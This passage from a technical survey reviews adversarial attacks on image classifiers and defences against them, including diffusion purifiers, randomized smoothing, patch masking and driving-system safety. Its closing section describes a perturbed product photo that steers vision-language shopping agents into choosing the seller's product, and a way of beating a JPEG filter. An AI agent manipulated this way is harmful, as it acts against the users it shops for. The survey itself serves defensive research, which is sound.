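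BPDA fails for another reason. When computing gradients, it usually replaces the filter with the identity function, which works only if the filter barely changes the image. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared how different purifiers alter a clean image and found that a diffusion purifier changes it considerably.

#### Why the number of draws matters

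DiffPure adds new random noise on every run, so the same image can be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Suppose the system classifies an image correctly on 95% of runs. An attack that checks the result once at each of 100 steps will almost certainly record at least one misclassification, and counting that as a successful attack overstates the attack's strength. Du and colleagues reran DiffAttack and scored its final images on new runs. Accuracy was 55.5% with one run per image and 61.6% when they averaged the outputs of 50 runs.

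Under their own attack, accuracy instead fell from 45.7% with one run to 42.75% with 50. Averaging strengthens whichever answer is more common, so it helps a defence against a weak attack and hurts it against a strong one. If each run is right 60% of the time, a majority of 50 runs is right about 90% of the time, but if each run is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 6% of the time.

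Repeating runs can't correct for a small sample of images. In a trial on 60 images, DiffPure's accuracy under attack averaged 56.7% over three repeats with 50 runs per image, but it was 41.8% under the same kind of attack on 510 images.

Exact gradients reduced accuracy even more for an older purifier, the energy-based model from *Stochastic Security*. That model moves an image towards more probable ones in 1,500 small random steps, and its developers had reported 54.9% accuracy under BPDA and EOT. With exact gradients, a smoothed version was 6.1% accurate, according to a paper co-written by Hill, one of the model's designers.

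A purifier also has to be trained on the kind of image it will clean. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was only 7.7% with a discrete diffusion model trained on a food dataset, and 37.9% with one trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

### Fixed filters and purifiers under the same attacks

Wang and colleagues put fixed filters and diffusion purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50 and attacked these systems on ImageNet-style photographs with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The first attack ran ordinary PGD on the network alone. The second ran PGD through the network and a small, publicly available diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then sent the resulting images to systems with different filters. The table gives the percentage of images each system misclassified.

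| Filter | Clean | PGD on the network alone | PGD through the small purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 average | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Noise and Gaussian blur | 11.0 | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |

The three diffusion purifiers do less harm to clean images than the fixed filters and are clearly better against an attacker who ignores the filter. Most of that advantage disappears against the second attack, where SSNI, which has the best clean score, does worse than JPEG.

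The attacker in the last column never saw the target's purifier. Wang and colleagues conclude that keeping a purifier secret offers little protection if a similar one is public. But the attacker did have the classifier, so the experiment doesn't cover a system that keeps both secret. Their headline success rate of 80.4% includes the network without any filter, and the average over the eight filters alone is 79.5%.

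Perturbations computed through the 5 by 5 averaging filter fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images. An attacker has to compute perturbations through a purifier at least roughly as strong as the target.

### Low-frequency attacks and the defences that followed

Diffusion purifiers, like Wiener filters, leave most of a low-frequency perturbation in place. If images followed a normal distribution with a fixed average spectrum, the best denoiser would be a Wiener filter. The noise that a purifier adds is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs are strongest at low ones, so denoising preserves most low-frequency content, including the perturbation.

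DiffBreak (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) is an attack that exploits this. It builds low-frequency perturbations and limits them with LPIPS, a measure of image similarity based on neural network features, instead of an L-infinity budget. Wesego and Rooshenas tested it in *TARO* (2026), where it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0% on CIFAR-10.

That 0% is not comparable with the figures at 8/255, because DiffBreak can change individual pixels by more than 8/255. In their transfer test, Wang and colleagues matched DiffBreak's LPIPS distance to that of their own attack. DiffBreak fooled DiffPure on 53.0% of images, and their attack fooled it on 63.6%.

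#### TARO

TARO adjusts the incoming image in a series of small steps instead of running the reverse process once. At each step it adds a small and a large amount of noise to separate copies of the current image and denoises both. The lightly noised copy gives a fine estimate u_f, which keeps detail and perhaps some of the perturbation. The heavily noised copy gives a coarse estimate u_c, which has lost more of both. TARO then moves the image towards

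$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

If a pixel is 100 in the coarse estimate and 110 in the fine one, a γ of 1.4 sets the target at 114, which is higher than both estimates. In one comparison of γ settings, accuracy under attack rose from 73.6% at γ = 0.5 to 87.0% at γ = 1.5, then fell to 55.8% at γ = 3.

The basic version, TARO-2, kept 88.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack that approximated the gradient through the purifier. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the whole purifier on 128 images, accuracy fell to 71.1%.

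Another version, TARO-2-AA, adds a second model trained on adversarial perturbations. It kept 87.5% in the same AutoAttack test and 90.1% under the low-frequency attack. The low-frequency test used 64 images in each of three trials and did not include the basic version. There is therefore some evidence that TARO-2-AA resists low-frequency perturbations, but part of its strength may come from training on generated attacks.

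Purifiers that adjust an image step by step are easy to test badly. Each step moves the image z by η times the gradient of some objective L, so the attacker needs the derivative of a gradient:

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t} = I - \eta\,\nabla^2 L(z_t)$$

A widely used software library treats the inner gradient as a constant by default, so the second term vanishes and the attack amounts to BPDA with the identity function. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored the term in a test of CLIPure, another step-by-step purifier, its accuracy dropped from the reported 91.1% to 0%.

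#### NADD

NADD uses far more noise than DiffPure, up to a level of 16. Pixel values in this kind of diffusion model usually run from −1 to 1, so that much noise hides nearly all of the image. To recover the object, NADD steers denoising towards the incoming image plus a small random offset.

If the incoming image is adversarial, this target contains the perturbation. When Nguyen and colleagues kept pulling toward it until the end, accuracy under attack was close to zero. They therefore stop pulling once the noise has fallen to about 0.6 and leave the rest to the denoiser. The noise still present at that point may do more to remove the perturbation than the much larger amount at the start.

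On 512 CIFAR-10 images, NADD kept 59.5% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per step, and 71.1% under AutoAttack. Nguyen and colleagues tested it with PGD, AutoAttack and BPDA, none of which confines the perturbation to low frequencies, so their results don't show whether NADD can withstand the low-frequency attack in DiffBreak.

### Purified images are not clean images

Wang and colleagues tested how closely purifiers restore the clean image by adding random changes of +16 or −16 levels to clean images and purifying the results. Some pixel values hardly moved in the output, but many more shifted in the same direction whether the added change was positive or negative. The researchers conclude that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and mostly smooth it into something else. This evidence is indirect because the changes were random, not adversarial.

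A purified image can also look right and still fool the classifier. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025), in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, therefore train a purifier whose target is the clean image after one PGD step in the reverse direction, which makes the classifier more certain of the correct answer. On CIFAR-10, this raised an existing purifier's accuracy from 73.1% to 86.1% under PGD attacks that ignored the purifier, and from 47.4% to 56.3% under BPDA on another network. With seven reverse steps instead of one, accuracy under the PGD attacks fell to 56.2%.

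Yeh and colleagues also design their full system to make adaptive attacks slow to compute. That deters an attacker with little computing power, but it isn't robustness by the standard of Athalye and colleagues.

All these purifiers rely on the clean image being close to the incoming one. *NAPPure* (2025) argues that standard purification methods are specialised for perturbations that the attacker adds to the image, because they ignore how an adversarial example arises. Blur and occlusion alter the image in other ways. A black sticker on a white sign changes the covered pixels by the whole brightness range, so a purifier that stays close to its input will keep the sticker. To remove blur, it would have to estimate which blur the attacker had applied.

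Ordinary image damage is often easier to correct than adversarial perturbations. On CIFAR-10 pictures with strong Gaussian noise, TARO-2 raised accuracy from 45.6% to 92.0%. Average accuracy over five kinds of damage, including snow and JPEG artefacts, rose from 76.3% to 89.1%, although accuracy on pictures with altered brightness fell slightly.

### Compression that invents detail

Learned compression is a kind of purifier that needs less compute. One network encodes the image in a compact form, and a second reconstructs the image from it. Some of these models are trained only to keep pixel errors small. Others are also trained for realism, so they replace lost details, such as the exact leaves of a tree, with plausible new ones.

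Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested whether realism helps by putting CRDR, a compressor with adjustable realism, in front of a ResNet-50. They attacked the combination on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Filter | Clean | 10 PGD steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRDR, low realism | 46.1 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
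| CRDR, high realism | 62.0 | 24.4 | 8.9 | 6.5 |

JPEG kept 0.02% after 400 steps. The realistic setting did better than both JPEG and the unrealistic setting, even after allowing for its higher clean accuracy. Räber and colleagues take this as evidence that realism gives real robustness rather than just masking the gradient. But accuracy was still falling between 200 and 400 steps, and 6.5% is too low to be a useful defence. Adding the realistic compressor to eleven leading robust classifiers lowered the accuracy of each.

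Another of their compressors, Hyperprior, kept 79% accuracy against the 400-step attack at the same budget. Accuracy was almost as high when they replaced the compressor's gradient with random numbers, so the gradient had given the attack no useful information. BPDA with a trained imitation of the compressor then cut accuracy to 0.02%.

### Compared with adversarial training

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, tests adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack. The table compares some of these networks with the purifiers, again on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network in the table dates from 2023, and later ones may score higher.

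| System | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2021 | 87.5 | 63.4 | AutoAttack |
| Adversarial training, 2023, larger network | 93.0 | 72.5 | PGD |
| DiffPure, continuous | 93.3 | 42.8 | PGD with adaptive steps, exact gradients |
| NADD | 90.2 | 59.5 | PGD |
| TARO-2 | 90.6 | 71.1 | AutoAttack |
| TARO-2-AA | 91.0 | 87.5 | AutoAttack |

The choice of attack can reverse the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues report that NADD beats adversarial training under AutoAttack, by 71.1% to 63.4% for networks of the same size. Under PGD, NADD scored 59.5% and the adversarially trained network 66.0%. An attacker can choose the more effective attack against each system, so each should be judged by its lower score, which is 59.5% for NADD and 63.4% for adversarial training. AutoAttack is often the weaker test of a randomised defence. In the same comparison, DiffPure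 scored 63.1% under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD.

This is also the main doubt about TARO-2-AA. Its 87.5% would be well above any adversarial training result in the table, but it comes from AutoAttack on 128 images, give or take about 6 points. Its PGD score of 86.9% comes from 20 steps with approximate gradients. Nobody has yet tested it with a long attack using exact gradients, like the one that lowered DiffPure's score.

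Purifiers compare better with adversarial training under L2 attacks. At a budget of 0.5, DiffPure kept 77.7% accuracy against an attack using exact gradients, while a network of the same type, adversarially trained specifically for L2 perturbations, kept 78.8% under AutoAttack. DiffPure was not trained against any attack.

Adversarial training adds no processing time once the network is in use, but purifiers do. Nguyen and colleagues timed them on an H100, a fast data-centre processor. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds for one ImageNet picture, a stronger variant with eight rounds of purification took 47 seconds, and NADD took 1.08 seconds. In tests by Mukta and colleagues, JPEG took less than a thousandth of a second on an ordinary processor.

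The realistic compressor takes about 15 milliseconds per photograph on a consumer graphics card. With five steps, TARO-2 processes 128 tiny CIFAR-10 images in 1.38 seconds, or about 11 milliseconds each. The CIFAR-10 tests used 20 steps and averaged 20 runs, which would take nearly a second per image.

Attacks on purifiers are slow too. The exact-gradient attack on DiffPure took about 18 minutes per image on a modest workstation, and the attack through the small public purifier took 2.3 minutes. The attacker runs the attack once for each adversarial image, whereas the defender has to purify every image that arrives.

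## Can a filtered system be proved robust?

Every figure so far for accuracy under attack depends on the attack researchers used, and a better attack can lower it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the system's answer, so it holds even against attacks nobody has invented yet. Such proofs exist for filters that add random noise, which protect against faint perturbations, and for filters that hide parts of the image, which protect against patches.

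### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise n has a standard deviation of σ at every pixel value, the smoothed system h is

$$h(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+n) = c\big)$$

Suppose the network f gives the most common class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below R changes the answer of h, where

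$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the standard normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof uses the fact that a perturbation r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by a fixed distance. Among all networks that give class A to 90% of the copies around x, this shift most affects the one whose wrong answers all lie at the far end of the cloud in the direction of r. The noise along that direction follows a normal distribution, so the boundary of class A lies 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a shift of 0.32 reduces the share of class A from 90% to 74%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%. Every other network with the same 90% keeps at least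 as large a share for A, so its answer cannot change under a shift smaller than 0.64.

The argument uses no other information about f, so it holds for any architecture and for an attacker who knows everything about the system. It also gives the largest radius that can be proved from these two probabilities alone.

A radius of 0.64 is small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.4 grey levels. Changing every value by 8 levels, the usual L-infinity budget, gives an L2 norm of about 12. The defender's noise is far larger, with a standard deviation of 127 levels.

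Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network. Cohen and colleagues guessed the class from 100 noisy copies, then used 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. The number of copies also limits the radius R, which cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 receive the same label.

An ordinary prediction takes only about 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, and the system abstains if no class is clearly ahead. On clean ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause abstentions with perturbations smaller than the certified radius. In the example above, a perturbation of 0.6 could cut class A's share to 53%, which the system cannot reliably distinguish from a tie using 100 copies.

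### Denoising before the vote

An ordinary network fails on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the network unchanged and put a denoiser g in front of it:

$$h(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(g(x+n)) = c\big)$$

The radius formula still holds, because the denoiser and network together are another classifier. Adding the denoiser turns smoothing into a filtering defence. The denoiser's task is easier than that of the earlier filters, because it only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added and doesn't have to find the attacker's perturbation.

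Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. At a radius of 0.5, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33% for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The denoiser was trained partly to preserve the label that the network gives to the clean image. When the researchers trained it on other networks instead, as a customer of an online vision service would have to, certified accuracy was 31%. They also certified predictions from four commercial services, including Google's and Amazon's, without access to the underlying models.

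In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model, run at the step whose noise level matches σ. The table compares the three approaches by certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent.

| L2 radius | Network trained on noise (2019) | Custom denoiser (2020) | Diffusion denoiser (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
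| 0.5 | 49 | 33 | 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 14 | 54.3 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 6 | 38.1 |
| 2.0 | 19 | – | 29.5 |
| 3.0 | 12 | – | 13.1 |

Part of the gain comes from a much better classifier, which reached 88.6% on clean images without the defence. At a radius of 3.0, another method that trains the network for smoothing had already reached 23.4%.

Each figure uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so a single system cannot achieve all the figures in a column. With σ = 0.25, the diffusion version had 82.8% clean accuracy but certified nothing at a radius of 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it could certify a radius of 3.0 on some images, but clean accuracy fell to 60.0%.

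Carlini and colleagues ran the denoiser only once per noisy copy, whereas DiffPure runs it many times. A single pass gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the full random process tends to add false details, sometimes from another class. The fresh noise at each step seems to be the problem, since an 18-step process with no added randomness did better than the single pass. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1.0, the 18-step process raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%.

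On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0% of images with an unchanged classifier and 65.5% after training it further on denoised images. DiffPure's 77.7% at the same radius is higher, but only the certified figures hold against every attack, barring a small chance of sampling error. None of these figures applies to the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, because covering it on these images would require an L2 radius of 1.74. Even at a radius of 1.0, Carlini and colleagues certified at most 36.4% of images, and the best earlier method in their comparison certified 39.8%.

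Later work has improved all parts of this system. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model. The paper reports 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, while the best earlier method in its comparison reached 36.0%.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, addressed the denoiser's errors. If the denoiser estimates the noise as ñ when the true noise is n, the classifier receives x + (n − ñ), which differs from the images it was trained on. They searched for noise that makes this error especially harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images. This improved certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it changes the classifier's weights.

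*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) sets a noise level for each image. An attacker might perturb the image to change that level, so a second smoothed network chooses the level and certifies the choice. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for the noise level and for the classification. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1.0 was 16 to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary the noise. The extra network added about 60% to the computation.

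### A certificate for every pixel

A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, and a single unstable one would reduce the radius for the whole segmentation to almost nothing. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) therefore lets the system abstain on individual pixels. The system assigns a class to a pixel only if the model predicts that class in more than a share τ of the noisy copies, which gives all the pixels it labels a radius of σΦ⁻¹(τ). With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.17.

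Testing so many pixels also increases the chance of a mistake. If each test had a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying an unstable pixel, an image could contain up to about 2,000 false certificates. The method corrects for this by keeping the chance of any false certificate in an image below 0.1%.

The table gives results for 100 Cityscapes images with τ = 0.75.

| System | Radius | mIoU (%) | Pixels without an answer (%) |
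|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 81 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25, full resolution | 0.17 | 59 | 11 |
| σ = 0.5, full resolution | 0.34 | 6 | 40 |
| σ = 0.5, half resolution | 0.34 | 54 | 10 |

Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, which explains the recovery in the last row. The full-resolution system took about 93 seconds per image, compared with half a second for the ordinary network. The guarantee is also extremely weak at this image size. Brightening every value by one grey level changes the image by an L2 distance of about 10, almost 60 times the guaranteed radius of 0.17.

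The system mostly abstains at the borders between classes. It would often have labelled these pixels wrongly, so abstaining has little effect on mIoU. However, borders make up much of a small object, so the system may abstain on a larger share of a distant pedestrian than of the road.

An attacker may also be able to create new gaps by making the system abstain on certified pixels. Fischer and colleagues state that certified pixels keep their output under attack, but the radius formula guarantees only that the most likely class stays the same. A perturbation inside the radius can cut that class's share from 75% to just over 50%, which is below the 75% threshold, so the system abstains on the pixel.

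*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) calls abstention a key limitation of randomized smoothing. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstention by giving unstable pixels a coarser class. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) changes the kind of noise instead. On face images with σ = 0.5, it achieved a certified mIoU of 57.4% and abstained on 13.8% of pixels, compared with 5.4% and 40.1% for ordinary smoothing. But its guarantee covers semantic variation, such as changes to facial features, so it does not replace a guarantee against arbitrary pixel changes.

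### Filters against patches

A patch attacker can change a small region of the image by any amount, for example with a sticker on a road sign. The smoothing radii above are too small to cover such changes, because turning a 32 by 32 pixel square from black to white already gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 55.

Early patch filters tried to detect adversarial patches and suppress them. Digital watermarking masks regions where the network's loss is unusually sensitive to the pixels, and local gradients smoothing darkens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) attacked both on ImageNet with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image. When the attack ignored the filter, watermarking kept 56% accuracy and gradient smoothing 78%. When the attack included the filter, accuracy fell to 13%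 and 14%, even though the attacker could place patches only in the corners.

Chiang and colleagues then built the first certified patch defence by calculating how far a patch could change each of the network's internal values. The defence required special training and worked only for small networks. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers parts of the image with blank squares, which allows a proof that works with any classifier.

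The masks must be large enough and close enough together that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, masks that start 33 pixels apart must be at least 64 pixels wide. Six positions in each direction are enough to cover the image, which gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of it.

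The system first classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and tries each mask in turn as a second mask. If all the resulting labels match that copy's original label, the system returns that label. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

Suppose the network classifies a clean image correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. When an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask, M, removes it completely. The proof then has three cases:

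- The first round cannot agree on a wrong label, because the copy with mask M gets the right one.
- A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because adding M removes the patch and produces the right label.
- If the majority is wrong, the copy with M is in the minority. Every second mask leaves its label correct, so it passes and the system returns the right answer.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer had 83.9% clean accuracy, less than a percentage point below the undefended network. It certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, while the best earlier method certified 26.0%. For a patch half as wide and half as high as the image, it certified 20.5%. The defence took about 0.67 seconds per image. A faster version with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds but certified 44.3% against the 2% patch.

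The network must still recognise the image when two masks hide part of it, and networks can fail badly at this on traffic signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on German signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7 to 4.8% of images. A single mask could hide the digits on a speed limit sign, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

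Training the networks on masked signs raised certified accuracy to 53.5–60.0%. In tests with actual patches, computed against the network alone, PatchCleanser lowered the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-50 from 76.6% to 74.6%, while a ResNet-50 trained on masked signs scored 85.7% with it. PatchCleanser therefore helped only after the researchers had retrained the network.

Some defences certify only that they will detect a patch. *PatchCensor* (2021) distinguishes this certified detection from certified recovery. Detection is easier to prove, but an attacker can make a system that only detects patches raise an alarm on every image and never give an answer. Minority Reports, an earlier masking method of this kind, reached 74.3% certified detection in tests by Xiang and colleagues.

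### Using certificates outside the test set

A defender can compute a smoothing certificate for an incoming image without knowing its true label. If the image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker's perturbation was smaller than that, the clean original would have received the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since the network may misclassify the clean image too.

PatchCleanser's certificate requires the clean image and its true label, which a deployed system does not have. The 62.1% figure estimates the share of similar images on which the system would withstand any permitted patch, but it does not show which incoming images are safe. *MRCert* (2026) introduced the first masking defence that can certify a recovered answer for an already patched image after deployment.

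The patch guarantee also depends on the defender's estimate of the size, shape and number of patches. The proof doesn't hold if the defender underestimates the size, but allowing for more possibilities lowers accuracy. On 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 63.2% against one square patch covering 2% of the image, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. Allowing any rectangle of up to 1%, instead of only a square, lowered certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

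Neither proof covers an attacker who combines a patch with a faint perturbation across the rest of the image. The patch exceeds the smoothing radius, and the faint perturbation remains after a mask removes the patch.

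## What does a filter add to a whole vision system?

In a benchmark, the attacker can change any pixel just before the network reads the image. In a working system, what the attacker can change depends on where the image comes from. A car records its own images, so an attacker normally has to alter something in the street. An online vision service or a web-browsing agent reads images that other people upload, so an attacker can choose every pixel. Most input filters target faint changes to pixels, so they are better suited to uploaded images than to images from a car's camera.

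### Stickers and pixel buffers

In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch assess attacks on cars partly by how well they scale. To change pixel values, an attacker would have to break into each vehicle and access its pixel buffer, the memory that holds the camera image, so they call this "probably a neglectable threat model". A sticker on a road sign scales far better because it can affect every car that passes.

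The case for using the Wiener filter on street scenes is weaker because Kapoor and colleagues tested it on faint perturbations spread over the whole frame, the attack the Bosch group considers least likely. The filter would leave most of a sticker in place, and masking defences suit stickers better.

Willers and colleagues also list JPEG compression among the initially promising defences that researchers soon broke. In 2020 they considered only two approaches at least partly effective. One was adversarial training with PGD, which engineers can adapt to stickers by training on them. The other was a training method that gives a provable bound on the network's loss under attack.

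### From a wrong output to a hazard

A wrong output does not always make a car behave dangerously. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in between, using the terms of the safety standard ISO 21448. In its example, the network's weakness is brittleness. An adversarial patch in the scene activates this weakness, so the patch is the triggering condition. The network then misses a stop sign (an output insufficiency), and the car may fail to stop (hazardous behaviour).

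Several things can keep an error in the network from causing the vehicle to fail. For example, if the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) makes the same distinction between an error in the network and a failure of the vehicle.

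An input filter can interrupt an attack before the network produces its output, while tracking and sensor fusion act later. Tracking combines detections over time, and Willers and colleagues point out that it can make up for an object missed in a single frame, since a pedestrian is unlikely to vanish within milliseconds. Missing the object in several consecutive frames is much more serious.

Tracking can increase or hide the benefit of a filter. Suppose a tracker accepts a sign if the network finds it in at least three of five frames. A sticker reduces the network's chance of finding the sign to 30% per frame, and a filter raises it to 70%. If the frames fail independently, the tracker accepts the sign 16% of the time without the filter and 84% with it. But the same sticker appears in every frame, so the errors will probably repeat. If all five frames succeed or fail together, the tracker's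 acceptance rates stay at 30% and 70%.

Sensor fusion combines the camera with other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Abrecht and colleagues list it as a possible mitigation for adversarial examples, alongside adversarial training. A lidar may detect a vehicle that a sticker hides from the camera network, but it helps less when the network misreads a speed limit. Fusion also depends on detecting when the camera network is unreliable, which is difficult because neural networks are often confident when they are wrong.

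### Tests that follow the vehicle

In *WIP*, a 2021 work-in-progress paper, Liang, Jiao and colleagues measured how an attack changes a car's path. They connected OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to a driving simulator and placed an adversarial patch resembling dirt on the road. The car moved more than a metre sideways, far enough to enter the opposite lane. It still left its lane when the attacker could alter only 30% of the patch's pixels. At 10% it stayed in the lane but drove less steadily.

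The patch worked partly because of how the planner handled uncertainty. OpenPilot's network predicts the lane lines, its confidence in them and a driving path. The planner relies on the lane lines when confidence is high and on the predicted path when it is low. Near the patch, confidence fell sharply, so the planner switched to the predicted path, which the attack had bent towards the wrong lane. This fallback came from the same network as the lane lines and was vulnerable to the same attack. The network also used information from earlier frames, but this did not prevent the attack.

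Confidence fell before the car reached the patch and before it began to drift. Liang and colleagues suggest that the system could treat such a drop as a warning and then rely on lidar, satellite positioning or earlier frames. They did not test this, and an attacker who knew about the warning might design a patch that keeps confidence high.

They also did not test an input filter. *ARB4WM* does score an agent's behaviour with and without filters, but in simulated control tasks that do not involve road traffic. A gain of 6 mIoU points from a filter therefore cannot be converted into metres of drift or avoided collisions.

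### Attackers who can only send queries

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) studied attackers who see only the labels a vision service returns. The service resizes, crops or compresses each image before classifying it. One such step made the best existing attacks up to seven times less effective than against the network alone.

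Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this to changes that the preprocessing discards. For example, if a service crops a 256 by 256 image to its central 224 by 224 pixels, 23% of the pixels have no effect on the output. An attacker who does not know about the crop puts part of every perturbation there. Rounding and compression also erase many small changes, so the attacker gets the same label and learns little.

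The protection disappears once the attacker knows the preprocessing. The same researchers built attacks that account for it and found them about as effective as attacks on the network without preprocessing. They also showed how to identify the preprocessing from the service's answers to a few hundred queries.

The number of queries may also be the wrong measure of how hard an attack is to carry out. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* considers systems that detect harmful content, where a query flagged as harmful can lead to slower service or a suspended account. Existing attacks send many such queries. A filter that lengthens the search could expose the attacker more often, if the operator monitors the queries and acts on them.

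### Preprocessing as a weak point

A preprocessing step can also create a vulnerability. Large photographs usually have to be shrunk before a network can process them, and some shrinking methods ignore most of the original pixels. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) covers attacks that exploit this to make a picture show one thing at full size and another after shrinking. A person who checks the original would not see the image the network receives. Enlarging an image is safer because it usually uses every pixel several times.

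The same paper reports that filters designed to prevent scaling attacks withstand attackers who know about them. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* tested a broader threat, in which an attacker with only query access targets the scaling step, its defence and the network together. Most existing scaling defences were ineffective against this attack. The two findings are compatible because a filter can stop someone from hiding a second picture and still leave the network open to ordinary adversarial examples.

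Some purifiers also shrink an image before cleaning it. Anyone who adds such a purifier has to test its scaling step as well as its denoiser.

### Agents that read web pages

Agents that shop on the web look at pictures uploaded by sellers, so pixel perturbations are a realistic threat. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) attacked agents built on openly available vision-language models. The seller could alter only the photograph of their product, by at most 8/255, and did not control its position among five products. The attack drew the model's attention to that photograph. The agents chose the product 83.7% of the time, up from 20.7% with the unaltered photograph.

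The attack also worked on most of the adapted versions of these models tested, but it hardly affected two commercial models. Checking the agent's actions would not help much, because buying an ordinary product looks legitimate. The seller can also test the picture on a local copy of the model before uploading it.

On one model, JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the attack's success from 93.3% to 21.6%, close to the 20% expected by chance. When Seip and Hein included JPEG in the attack, success rose to 53.3%. They did not test diffusion purifiers, which they considered too slow for an agent that has to clean an image at every step.

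*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) then tested them on similar shop pages. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, and had to pick a requested product from five. The attacker could change the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255. Changes of this size are visible, but people could still recognise the products.

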